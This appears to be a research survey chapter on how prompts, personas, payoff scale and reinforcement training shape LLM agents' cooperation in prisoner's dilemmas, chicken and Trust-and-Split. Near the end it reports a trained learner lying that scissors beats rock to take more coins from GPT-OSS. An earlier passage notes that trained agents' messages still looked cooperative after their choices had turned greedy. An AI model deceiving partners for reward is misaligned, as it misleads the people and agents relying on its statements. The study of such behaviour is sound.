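The Arabic and Chinese prompts contained an error inherited from *FAIRGAME*. They described the outcomes as penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. The error makes comparisons between languages unreliable, but the same pattern appears in the English prompts alone, where Grok's cooperation rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest, while Gemini's fell from 94% to 60%.

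Grok's cooperation also didn't change steadily with the stakes. It was 88% at a scale of 10, 65% at 100 and 86% at 1,000, and the dip at 100 appeared in all five languages. Most of the dip came from agents with the cooperative persona, whose rate went from about 77% to 40% and back to 75%. An agent that grew steadily more generous, more selfish or more careful as the stakes rose would not show this pattern, so Grok may have been reacting to the particular numbers in the prompt.

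### What a change of reward would predict

Rescaling can tell apart two of the changes of reward discussed earlier, an altruism weight and a fixed bonus for cooperating.

In a single round at scale λ, an agent facing a cooperator loses 2λ if it cooperates and nothing if it defects. Against a defector, it loses 10λ if it cooperates and 6λ if it defects. Its loss is therefore 2λ or 4λ larger when it cooperates, so a selfish agent that always chooses its best reply should defect at every scale.

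If the agent has an altruism weight w, the general thresholds given earlier imply that cooperating is better against a cooperator when w is above 2λ/10λ, or 0.2, and against a defector when w is above 4λ/10λ, or 0.4. λ cancels out of both, so a persona that raises w from 0 to 0.5 should turn a defector into a cooperator at every scale.

A fixed bonus doesn't cancel out, because the extra penalty grows with λ and the bonus stays the same. With a bonus worth 3 points, the predictions are:

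| Scale | Extra penalty for cooperating | Altruism weight of 0.5 | Fixed bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 or 0.4 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | 2 or 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates only with a cooperator |
| 10 | 20 or 40 | Cooperates | Defects |

A persona that reweights payoffs therefore has the same effect at any stakes, while the effect of one that adds a fixed bonus shrinks as the stakes rise. Over ten rounds, later penalties grow by the same factor as the current one, so the altruist's choice still doesn't depend on λ if its expectations about its partner stay the same.

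Real agents also make errors, which may become rarer when more is at stake. The altruist's persona would then have little effect at tiny stakes and more at large ones. But neither kind of reward makes an agent less cooperative than a selfish one at any scale.

### Selfish agents that cooperated more

At small stakes, the personas worked backwards. The next table gives the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. At scales of 0.01 and 0.1, the prompt contains no penalty above 1. At the other eight, it does:

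| Model | Penalties of 1 or less | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini and nearly disappeared for GPT. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when called selfish at every scale. At the smallest scale, Qwen agents cooperated about 93% of the time when told they were selfish and 3% when told they were cooperative.

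Han and colleagues also ran a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and reported it separately because its provider labelled it a preview that might change. They say the results did not influence this decision. For this model, the cooperative persona raised cooperation by 57.7 points at the two small scales and by 68.0 at the others. That is close to the constant effect expected from reweighted payoffs, so even in this experiment, not every model showed the backward effect.

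Claude also behaved as reweighted payoffs predict over most of the range. Its persona effect stayed between 16 and 28 points at scales from 0.25 to 1,000, a 4,000-fold increase in stakes, but it was −23 points at a scale of 0.1. A researcher who tried only scales of 1, 10 and 100 would have missed this reversal and found good evidence that the persona acts like an altruism weight.

### Could the interrogation story explain it?

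In a story about an interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police. Han and colleagues think this is the most likely reason Qwen and Grok responded backwards, though they did not test it. If so, the agents followed the persona, but helping the police counted as defection in the experiment.

The same ambiguity might explain why Claude and Gemini reversed. Suppose "cooperative" gives an agent a fixed motive to help the interrogator and a concern for its partner that grows with the penalties. The fixed motive could outweigh the concern when the penalties are tiny but not when they are large. The agent's choice would then change with the size of the penalties even though its reward was consistent.

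This explanation fits less well for Qwen. At a scale of 1,000, cooperating in a single round leaves an agent 2,000 or 4,000 points worse off, yet Qwen agents told they were selfish still cooperated about 69% of the time. A fixed motive would have to be worth thousands of points to cause that. The difference between Qwen's personas did shrink as the stakes grew, but only from 90 to 57 points over a 100,000-fold increase.

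The story also weakens the claim that behaviour should not change. As Han and colleagues point out, the theory predicts no change only for an agent that cares about nothing except the stated penalties. Loyalty to a partner doesn't grow with λ, so a loyal agent could reasonably cooperate when betrayal would save it 0.02 points and defect when it would save 2,000. But this predicts less cooperation at larger scales, and Grok and GPT cooperated more.

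Another possibility is that the models process small numbers differently, since payoffs below 1 are rare in text and split into different tokens. In a small check with Gemini 3.5, writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, whereas moving from a scale of 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost 10. Decimal points alone are also unlikely to have caused the reversal, because the penalties at a scale of 0.25 (0.5, 1.5 and 2.5) contain them too, and Claude and Gemini had already reversed at that scale.

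The models also do not seem to imitate people. In the experiments that Han and colleagues review, raising the stakes usually affects people modestly, and mostly when the sums are large relative to their income. The models changed most at the lowest stakes, where no person would notice a difference. Running the same games without the interrogation story, or with "loyal to your partner" in place of "cooperative", would show how much of the backward effect comes from the story.

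### The same persona as a paragraph, a list or a table

Layout is another feature that should not matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described one persona in a paragraph, a bullet list and a table. The persona was a strategic player who aims to maximise its payoff. The agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each condition had 30 runs.

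They varied two other parts of the prompt separately. The instructions for the game used standard terms, moral terms ("cooperate fairly" and "exploit") or terms of risk. The record of earlier rounds was a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. A follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions when two copies of a model played each other, in percentage points:

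| What varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the record | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

For GPT-5.2, cooperation was 98% when the persona was written as a paragraph and 23% when it was written as a bullet list. The effect of the record's format could be due to chance for every model except GPT-5.2, and the effect of the wording on Gemini could also be due to chance.

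Rewording the game changed its meaning as well as its form. "Exploit" adds a moral judgement, which a model might reasonably take into account. The risk version misleadingly described cooperation as safer and defection as riskier, although defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Surprisingly, these changes in meaning affected three of the four models less than a change in the persona's layout did.

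Layout could even determine whether GPT-5.2 pursued its stated goal. Against a program that always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. Constant cooperation earns 3 points per round against this program and constant defection earns 5, so agents with the paragraph must have cooperated practically every time and agents with the table must have defected practically every time. An agent that doesn't know its opponent might cooperate for fear of retaliation, but the layout gives it no reason to fear retaliation more or less.

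Layout usually had a larger effect when models played each other than when they played fixed programs. For GPT-5.2, the gap between the paragraph and the bullet list averaged 27 points against four fixed programs and 75 points between two GPT-5.2 agents. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini but shrank for DeepSeek. Retaliation probably explains the growth. When both players respond to each other, a slightly greater tendency to defect can start a series of defections and greatly change the outcome of a repeated game.

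### Forty choices and one sentence

Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, found an even larger effect from a single sentence. GPT-4.1 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a stated chance of another round after each one. With no persona in the prompt, it never cooperated in the first round, whatever that chance was.

Nakajima then replaced one passage of the prompt at a time to find which mattered most. One replacement reworded the sentence giving the chance that "the session continues with another round" to say "goes on for one more round", and moved it to a different place in the prompt. In 20 fresh games with each version, agents cooperated in 0 of 40 first-round choices with the original sentence and 37 of 40 with the new one.

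The wording and the position changed together, so either could be responsible. Nakajima chose this sentence because it had produced the largest difference in the search, so it is an extreme case. The fresh games show that the effect was real, but most rewordings probably do much less. In 640 single-round games, a different rewording raised GPT-4.1's cooperation by only 0.6 points on average, with a standard error of 2.1.

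Announcing that the game would repeat had a much larger effect than ordinary rewording. With one version of the prompt, agents cooperated 10% of the time in a single-round game. With the same version in a repeated game, they cooperated in the first round 75% of the time when the chance of another round was 10%, and 100% of the time when it was 90%. These were opening moves, so the agents could not have been responding to their partners' moves.

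Rewards can justify cooperation when a game is repeated, but a 10% chance of another round is well below the 50% required in the earlier example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. GPT-4.1 seems to have responded more to the idea of a repeated game than to the chance of it continuing.

Nakajima also gave GPT-4.1 sixteen personas, each with a name, an age, an occupation and traits such as "patient" or "competitive". Averaged over the personas, raising the chance of another round from 10% to 90% increased cooperation by about 8 points with either sentence. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of 33, so the true effect of this chance, which should matter, could be large or absent. When there was no persona, the form of the sentence stating the chance had an enormous effect.

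The names of the moves could also override the payoffs. In a single round, Nakajima swapped the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" and kept the payoffs in place, so the move called "Defect" now earned less whatever the other player did. Without a persona, GPT-4.1 still chose "Defect" in all 40 cases. The model may have learned that defecting is the correct answer to a prisoner's dilemma and applied this to the word instead of the payoffs. Agents with personas tended to choose the move that earned more, but it was called "Cooperate", so it's unclear whether they were following the payoffs or the name.

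### What averaging over prompts can repair

Some of these effects would not damage a reward analysis much. Suppose a persona raises cooperation from 20% to 50% in one layout and from 50% to 80% in another. The persona multiplies the odds of cooperating by 4 in both layouts, which gives an implied reward of 1.39 each time. A researcher can then remove the effect of layout by comparing the personas within each layout and averaging the results.

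Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of options affected models' decisions. In Han and colleagues' prompts, defecting was always Option A, so an agent biased toward "A" would have seemed less cooperative. A constant bias can't explain why play changed with the scale, and it would be easy to cancel by swapping the options in half the games. The format of the record also had small effects for most models, so testing a few alternative formats would probably be enough.

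Averaging across versions is misleading if the persona's effect depends on the version. For Claude, the difference between the personas averages about +12 points over the ten scales, but only because eight of the ten include penalties above 1. With equal numbers of small and large scales, the average would be close to zero, and the persona would seem to have no effect even though it changed play at every scale. Running more games would make the average more precise but would not fix this problem.

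The results on rescaling are therefore the most damaging to a reward analysis. The changes remain after averaging over five languages. A reward is supposed to act on payoffs, so a researcher can't dismiss their size as a detail of presentation. An altruism weight fitted to Claude at a scale of 1 might still predict its play at 1,000, but it would predict the wrong direction for the persona's effect at 0.1. For Grok, a weight fitted at 10 would fail at 100.

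We don't yet know whether persona layout is noise in this sense, because Ye and colleagues varied the layout of only one persona. Testing a selfish and a generous persona, each written as a paragraph, a list and a table, would show whether the difference in play between them stays the same across layouts. If it doesn't, the implied reward depends on the layout as well as the persona.

The effect of wording on GPT-4.1's cooperation depended on whether the model had a persona. Without one, the new sentence about continuing raised cooperation by more than 90 points. With the sixteen personas, it raised average cooperation by only 7 or 8. Adding a persona therefore increased cooperation on average under the old sentence, from zero to between 35% and 43%, but reduced it under the new one, from 93% to between 43% and 51%. An implied reward calculated by comparing play with and without a persona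 would have opposite signs under the two sentences.

Comparisons between personas were steadier. Nakajima had classed eight personas as likely to cooperate because they had at least two of the traits agreeable, patient and risk-averse. These eight cooperated between 51 and 72 points more than the other eight under both sentences and both chances of another round. For GPT-4.1, a reward inferred from the difference between two groups of personas would at least have kept its direction, even though no prompt gave a neutral baseline for either group.

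## What becomes of a prompt's effect when agents learn?

The prompted agents described so far had fixed weights while they played. If a developer trains them by reward in the same game, they still read the prompt at every move, but their response to it can change. The prompt determines how an agent plays at the start of training, and the reward then shifts its play from there. How much of the prompt's effect remains depends on the training method and the game.

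### What the penalty preserves

In training with a penalty for departing from the original model, the best policy multiplies each move's original probability by exp(reward/β). A prompt changes those original probabilities. Suppose one prompt makes a model cooperate 80% of the time and another 20%, and training then gives 3 points more for defecting than for cooperating. With β = 1.08, the best policy has odds of cooperating about 16 times lower under either prompt:

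| Cooperation before training | After training, β = 1.08 | After training, β = 0.216 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | practically 0% |
| 20% | 1.5% | practically 0% |

The odds of cooperating are 16 times higher under the first prompt than under the second for any β. But the gap between the two cooperation rates shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 18, and it vanishes when the penalty is weak. The calculation assumes that training finds the best policy and that each move's reward stays the same. The second assumption fails when the opponent is also learning.

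### Different prompts, similar endings

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about 2 billion weights, to play each other. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated its weights after each 20-round episode to increase its own payoff. The other, called a shaper, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of all the outcomes so far, so it could learn how its moves affected what its opponent learned. Opponent shaping is unrelated to reward shaping and adds nothing to the reward.

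In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point each per round. A shaper earned 3.96 against an ordinary learner, which earned 0.10. The learner was cooperating with an opponent that nearly always defected, although it was trained to maximise its own payoff and would have earned at least 1 by always defecting.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the prompt in two ways. One version gave the payoffs in a table, and another listed the moves in reverse order. They also tested both versions in the game of chicken, where each player swerves or goes straight. Two players who swerve get 2 each, and two who go straight lose 5 each. If only one goes straight, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. As in the snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. After training, the average payoffs over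 five runs were:

| Prompt | Prisoner's dilemma: shaper, opponent | Chicken: shaper, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.96, 0.10 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Payoffs in a table | 3.50, 0.53 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| Moves in reverse order | 3.99, 0.02 | 2.77, 1.23 |

The new prompts greatly changed how the agents played at first, especially in the prisoner's dilemma, but the shaper still exploited its opponent. This supports the view that the prompt set a starting point and training largely determined the outcome.

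The same training procedure did not always overcome the prompt. With the moves in reverse order, both players began by cooperating, or by swerving in chicken, in about 99% of rounds. They so rarely tried anything else that in some runs their play never changed. Garcia Segura and colleagues largely solved this by adding a bonus for varying the moves, which faded to zero during training, but both players still kept swerving in one of the five runs of chicken. The researchers also adjusted the learning rate and other settings for some of the new prompts, so the results show that training can overcome these prompts when someone tunes it to do so.

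The table of payoffs also had a lasting effect, lowering the shaper's score by almost half a point per round in the prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues think this probably came from how the shaper itself played at the start, because shapers did equally well whether their opponents started out more cooperative or less.

### When a label decides who wins

Two ordinary learners playing chicken end in one of two equilibria, where one player always goes straight and the other always swerves. To check their method, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one ordinary learner a running count of the outcomes in the current episode. That learner won four of five runs and averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, so the count seemed to help.

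They then relabelled the opponent's moves from S and G to N and M. The payoffs and the training stayed the same, but the informed player now lost all five runs, earning 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00.

The starting point probably matters so much because of the payoffs. If the other player swerves with probability s, swerving is worth 1 + s on average and going straight is worth 8s − 5, so going straight is better only if the other player swerves more than 6 times in 7. The player that goes straight more often at first gives the other a stronger reason to swerve, and once the other swerves often enough, going straight becomes the best reply. In 40% of the earliest rounds under the original labels, the informed player went straight and its opponent swerved, while in 46% of those under the new labels, the informed player swerved and its opponent went straight.

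Here training amplified the prompt's effect, turning a difference in the frequency of opening moves into a complete difference in who won. Potential-based shaping likewise affected which equilibrium Devlin and Kudenko's agents learned. Wiewiora showed that such shaping is equivalent to changing an agent's initial value estimates, so it is natural to compare the prompt to a starting point. However, relabelling a move can favour one action over another, which Wiewiora's change to the initial estimates cannot do.

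A different training method removed the effect. A shaper won consistently against the opponent with the labels N and M, earning 2.99.

### Training away a cooperative start

A model's cooperative tendencies from earlier training can disappear in the same way as a prompt's effect. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to maximise their own rewards in three repeated games. In each game, every model ended close to the reward that two greedy players would earn, though in the prisoner's dilemma all had started above it.

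One of the games, Trust-and-Split, also lets the players talk. In each round they divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then each claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to them. Players earn an average of 50 points each per round if they always give all the coins to the player with the winning hand, and 27.5 if they both always claim all ten.

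After ordinary training, the agents honestly reported their hands and then claimed all the coins. Their messages still looked cooperative, so someone who read only the conversation would have missed how training had changed their choices.

Piche and colleagues tried two alternatives with Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights. In one, each agent's reward was the sum of both players' rewards, which amounts to an altruism weight of one half. In the other, they kept each agent's own reward but changed the learning algorithm to one called Advantage Alignment. It relies on a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better a move turned out than the average. The credit for a move in round t is

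credit = A(t) + c · B(t) · [discounted sum of the agent's earlier advantages]

where A(t) is the agent's own advantage, B(t) is the other player's, and c sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, moves that help the other player get extra credit. If it has been doing badly, the same moves lose credit. The algorithm thus encourages the agent to be generous after good treatment and to withdraw its generosity after bad treatment.

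In Trust-and-Split, the average rewards per round were:

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The summed reward produced almost perfect cooperation between copies of an agent but left the agent defenceless against a greedy player. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were much better protected. They were not entirely fair, since they earned 44.9 against the unconditional cooperators, who earned 37.1.

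The added term was essential. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents earned about 2.96 per round with it and 1.0 without it. Even with the term, agents ended up greedy in two of eight runs of Trust-and-Split, and training a different model, Olmo 3, failed when its answers became malformed. Piche and colleagues used one prompt format throughout, so their results do not show whether another prompt would have led ordinary training to a better outcome.

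The researchers tested whether a prompt could replace the training. They told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. It roughly followed the strategy in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split or in a related game without messages. The model only has to copy the other player's last move in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas in Trust-and-Split it has to compare hands, check whether the other player lied and work out whether that player's claim was fair. A more capable model might manage this, so the failure does not show that no prompt could replace the training.

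### A utility in the prompt or in the weights

A developer who wants an agent to have particular values can describe them in the prompt or train the model on choices that express them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, compared the two using GPT-4o. They defined an agent's utility as

U = (1 − κ) · (own expected payoff) + κ · (own expected payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

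A self-interested agent has κ = 0. The moral agent has κ = 0.5, so it puts half the weight on what would happen if everyone acted as it does. This differs from altruism because the formula doesn't include the other player's payoff.

They then generated 400 prisoner's dilemmas for each agent, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. For each game they calculated the choices that maximised the agent's utility, wrote out the calculation and fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce it. The utility determined which answers the model learned to copy but was never used to reward the model's own answers, so this was not reinforcement learning.

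In the prompted versions, GPT-4o received a description of the same attitudes. The self-interested version had the goal of earning as many points as possible for itself. The table gives cooperation as a percentage, averaged over six sets of payoffs:

| Version of GPT-4o | Moving first | Replying to cooperation | Replying to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| Prompted to be self-interested | 66 | 100 | 34 |
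| Fine-tuned to be self-interested | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted to be moral | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to be moral | 98 | 89 | 6 |

A self-interested player who moves second should always defect, because defecting earns more after either opening move and the game then ends. The prompted model instead cooperated whenever the first player did. The instruction to be selfish also made it more likely to cooperate with a defector, which loses points and has no obvious selfish purpose. The fine-tuned model made neither mistake.

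This comparison favours fine-tuning, because the training examples contained the decision procedure, worked calculations and, for the moral agent, the formula, all of which the prompts lacked. The models also had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left a prompted GPT-4o no room to work through the game. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, almost never cooperated in these games, even without a selfish instruction or fine-tuning. Putting the formula and some worked examples in GPT-4o's prompt would be a fairer test of prompting.

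Fine-tuning also instilled at least one habit that did not follow from the utility. The self-interested model always cooperated when it moved first, even when defecting had the higher expected payoff under its stated expectations. In one game, the expected payoffs were about 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set included too many games in which cooperating first was the right choice.

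The habits were more visible in games outside the training. In an ultimatum game, a responder could accept 15 points or reject the offer and get 10. The fine-tuned self-interested model never accepted, while the original GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time. In a trust game where keeping the money always paid more, the fine-tuned model returned money in 55% of cases. That was still closer to self-interest than the original model, which returned money 95% of the time.

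The instructions used during fine-tuning may have had a lasting effect of their own. Lu and colleagues trained another self-interested version without cues about the agent's identity, and it returned money in only 9% of cases in the trust game. They call the influence of such cues limited, which seems to understate it for this game. The difference between the two versions could also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

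Fine-tuning did not make the models immune to later prompts either. Lu and colleagues placed them in the pricing market used by Fish and her co-authors, with the same profitability and undercutting prompts. Each pair of identical agents played three runs per prompt, and the average prices in the last 20 periods were:

| Agents | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
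| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned to be self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned to be moral | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.20 |

After fine-tuning, the prompt still moved prices in the same direction, with about 80% of its original effect on the self-interested agents and 65% on the moral ones. Three runs are too few to trust the exact percentages. It is not surprising that much of the effect remained, because the fine-tuning used a different game and did not train the models to ignore the wording of a pricing prompt.

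### Searching for a reward and searching for a prompt

Designers usually find a good reward by trial and error, as they do other parts of the training signal. Piche and colleagues tried three values for the strength of the added term in Advantage Alignment and two discount factors. They kept the lowest strength that reliably prevented greedy play. When the term was too strong, agents could increase it by doing badly, since two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. Testing each setting required a new training run, which in Trust-and-Split took about 48 hours on one high-end processor.

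Searching for a prompt can take far less computation. Garcia Segura and colleagues wanted opponents that would start by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. They tried all 325 pairs of capital letters as names for the two moves and read the model's probabilities directly, without any training. For each target, they kept the pair that came closest on average over five situations.

The pair they chose for 25% called cooperation "I" and defection "X". With it, the model cooperated 12% of the time in the first round, but 75% of the time after one of the outcomes in which only one player had cooperated. The search could therefore match an average with a strategy that nobody would have designed. The choice of names controlled how the opponents started but made little difference after training, when all three kinds earned less than 0.1 points per round against a shaper.

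Language models can also run the search themselves, as in Gallego's experiments, where they rewrote programs for Gathering and Cleanup. Showing them social measures alongside the reward seemed to help in Cleanup but not in Gathering. The measures guided the search but did not change its goal.

A similar loop could revise the agents' system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else. The loop would have to try each candidate in the game and rank the results by some number, so writing the objective in words would not remove the need to decide what to measure. A search that keeps the best of many prompts may also select a quirk of wording. Nakajima's search found such a sentence, whose large effect on GPT-4.1 almost disappeared once the agents had personas. A prompt found by search should therefore be tested with new layouts, personas and stakes before anyone relies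 on it.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that objectives stated in language can replace hand-designed rewards. It proposes experiments to test this but reports none. The evidence from Lu's and Piche's teams suggests two obstacles. A model may not act on an objective it has just read, as happened when GPT-4o was told to be selfish, or it may be unable to carry out a strategy even when the prompt describes it exactly. Both results come from older or smaller models, and newer ones may follow such objectives better. But if developers then train those models on individual payoffs, the training could still undo the prompt's effect.

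### Changing the rules instead

*CoopEval* (2026) instead changes the rules of the game and leaves the agents' dispositions alone. One such rule is the contract described earlier, under which players hand over part of what they earn. The advantage is that once a rule like this gives each player a higher payoff for cooperating, training on individual payoffs reinforces a friendly prompt and works against a hostile one.

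The rules have to be enforceable, and whoever writes the prompt may have no power to change them. A partner's strategy can sometimes have the same effect as enforceable rules. Piche and colleagues trained a new agent purely on its own reward against a fixed agent that had learned through Advantage Alignment. The new agent learned to cooperate because the fixed agent punished greedy claims. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to low reasoning effort and had no such training, a learner instead learned to take more than its share, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS accepted.
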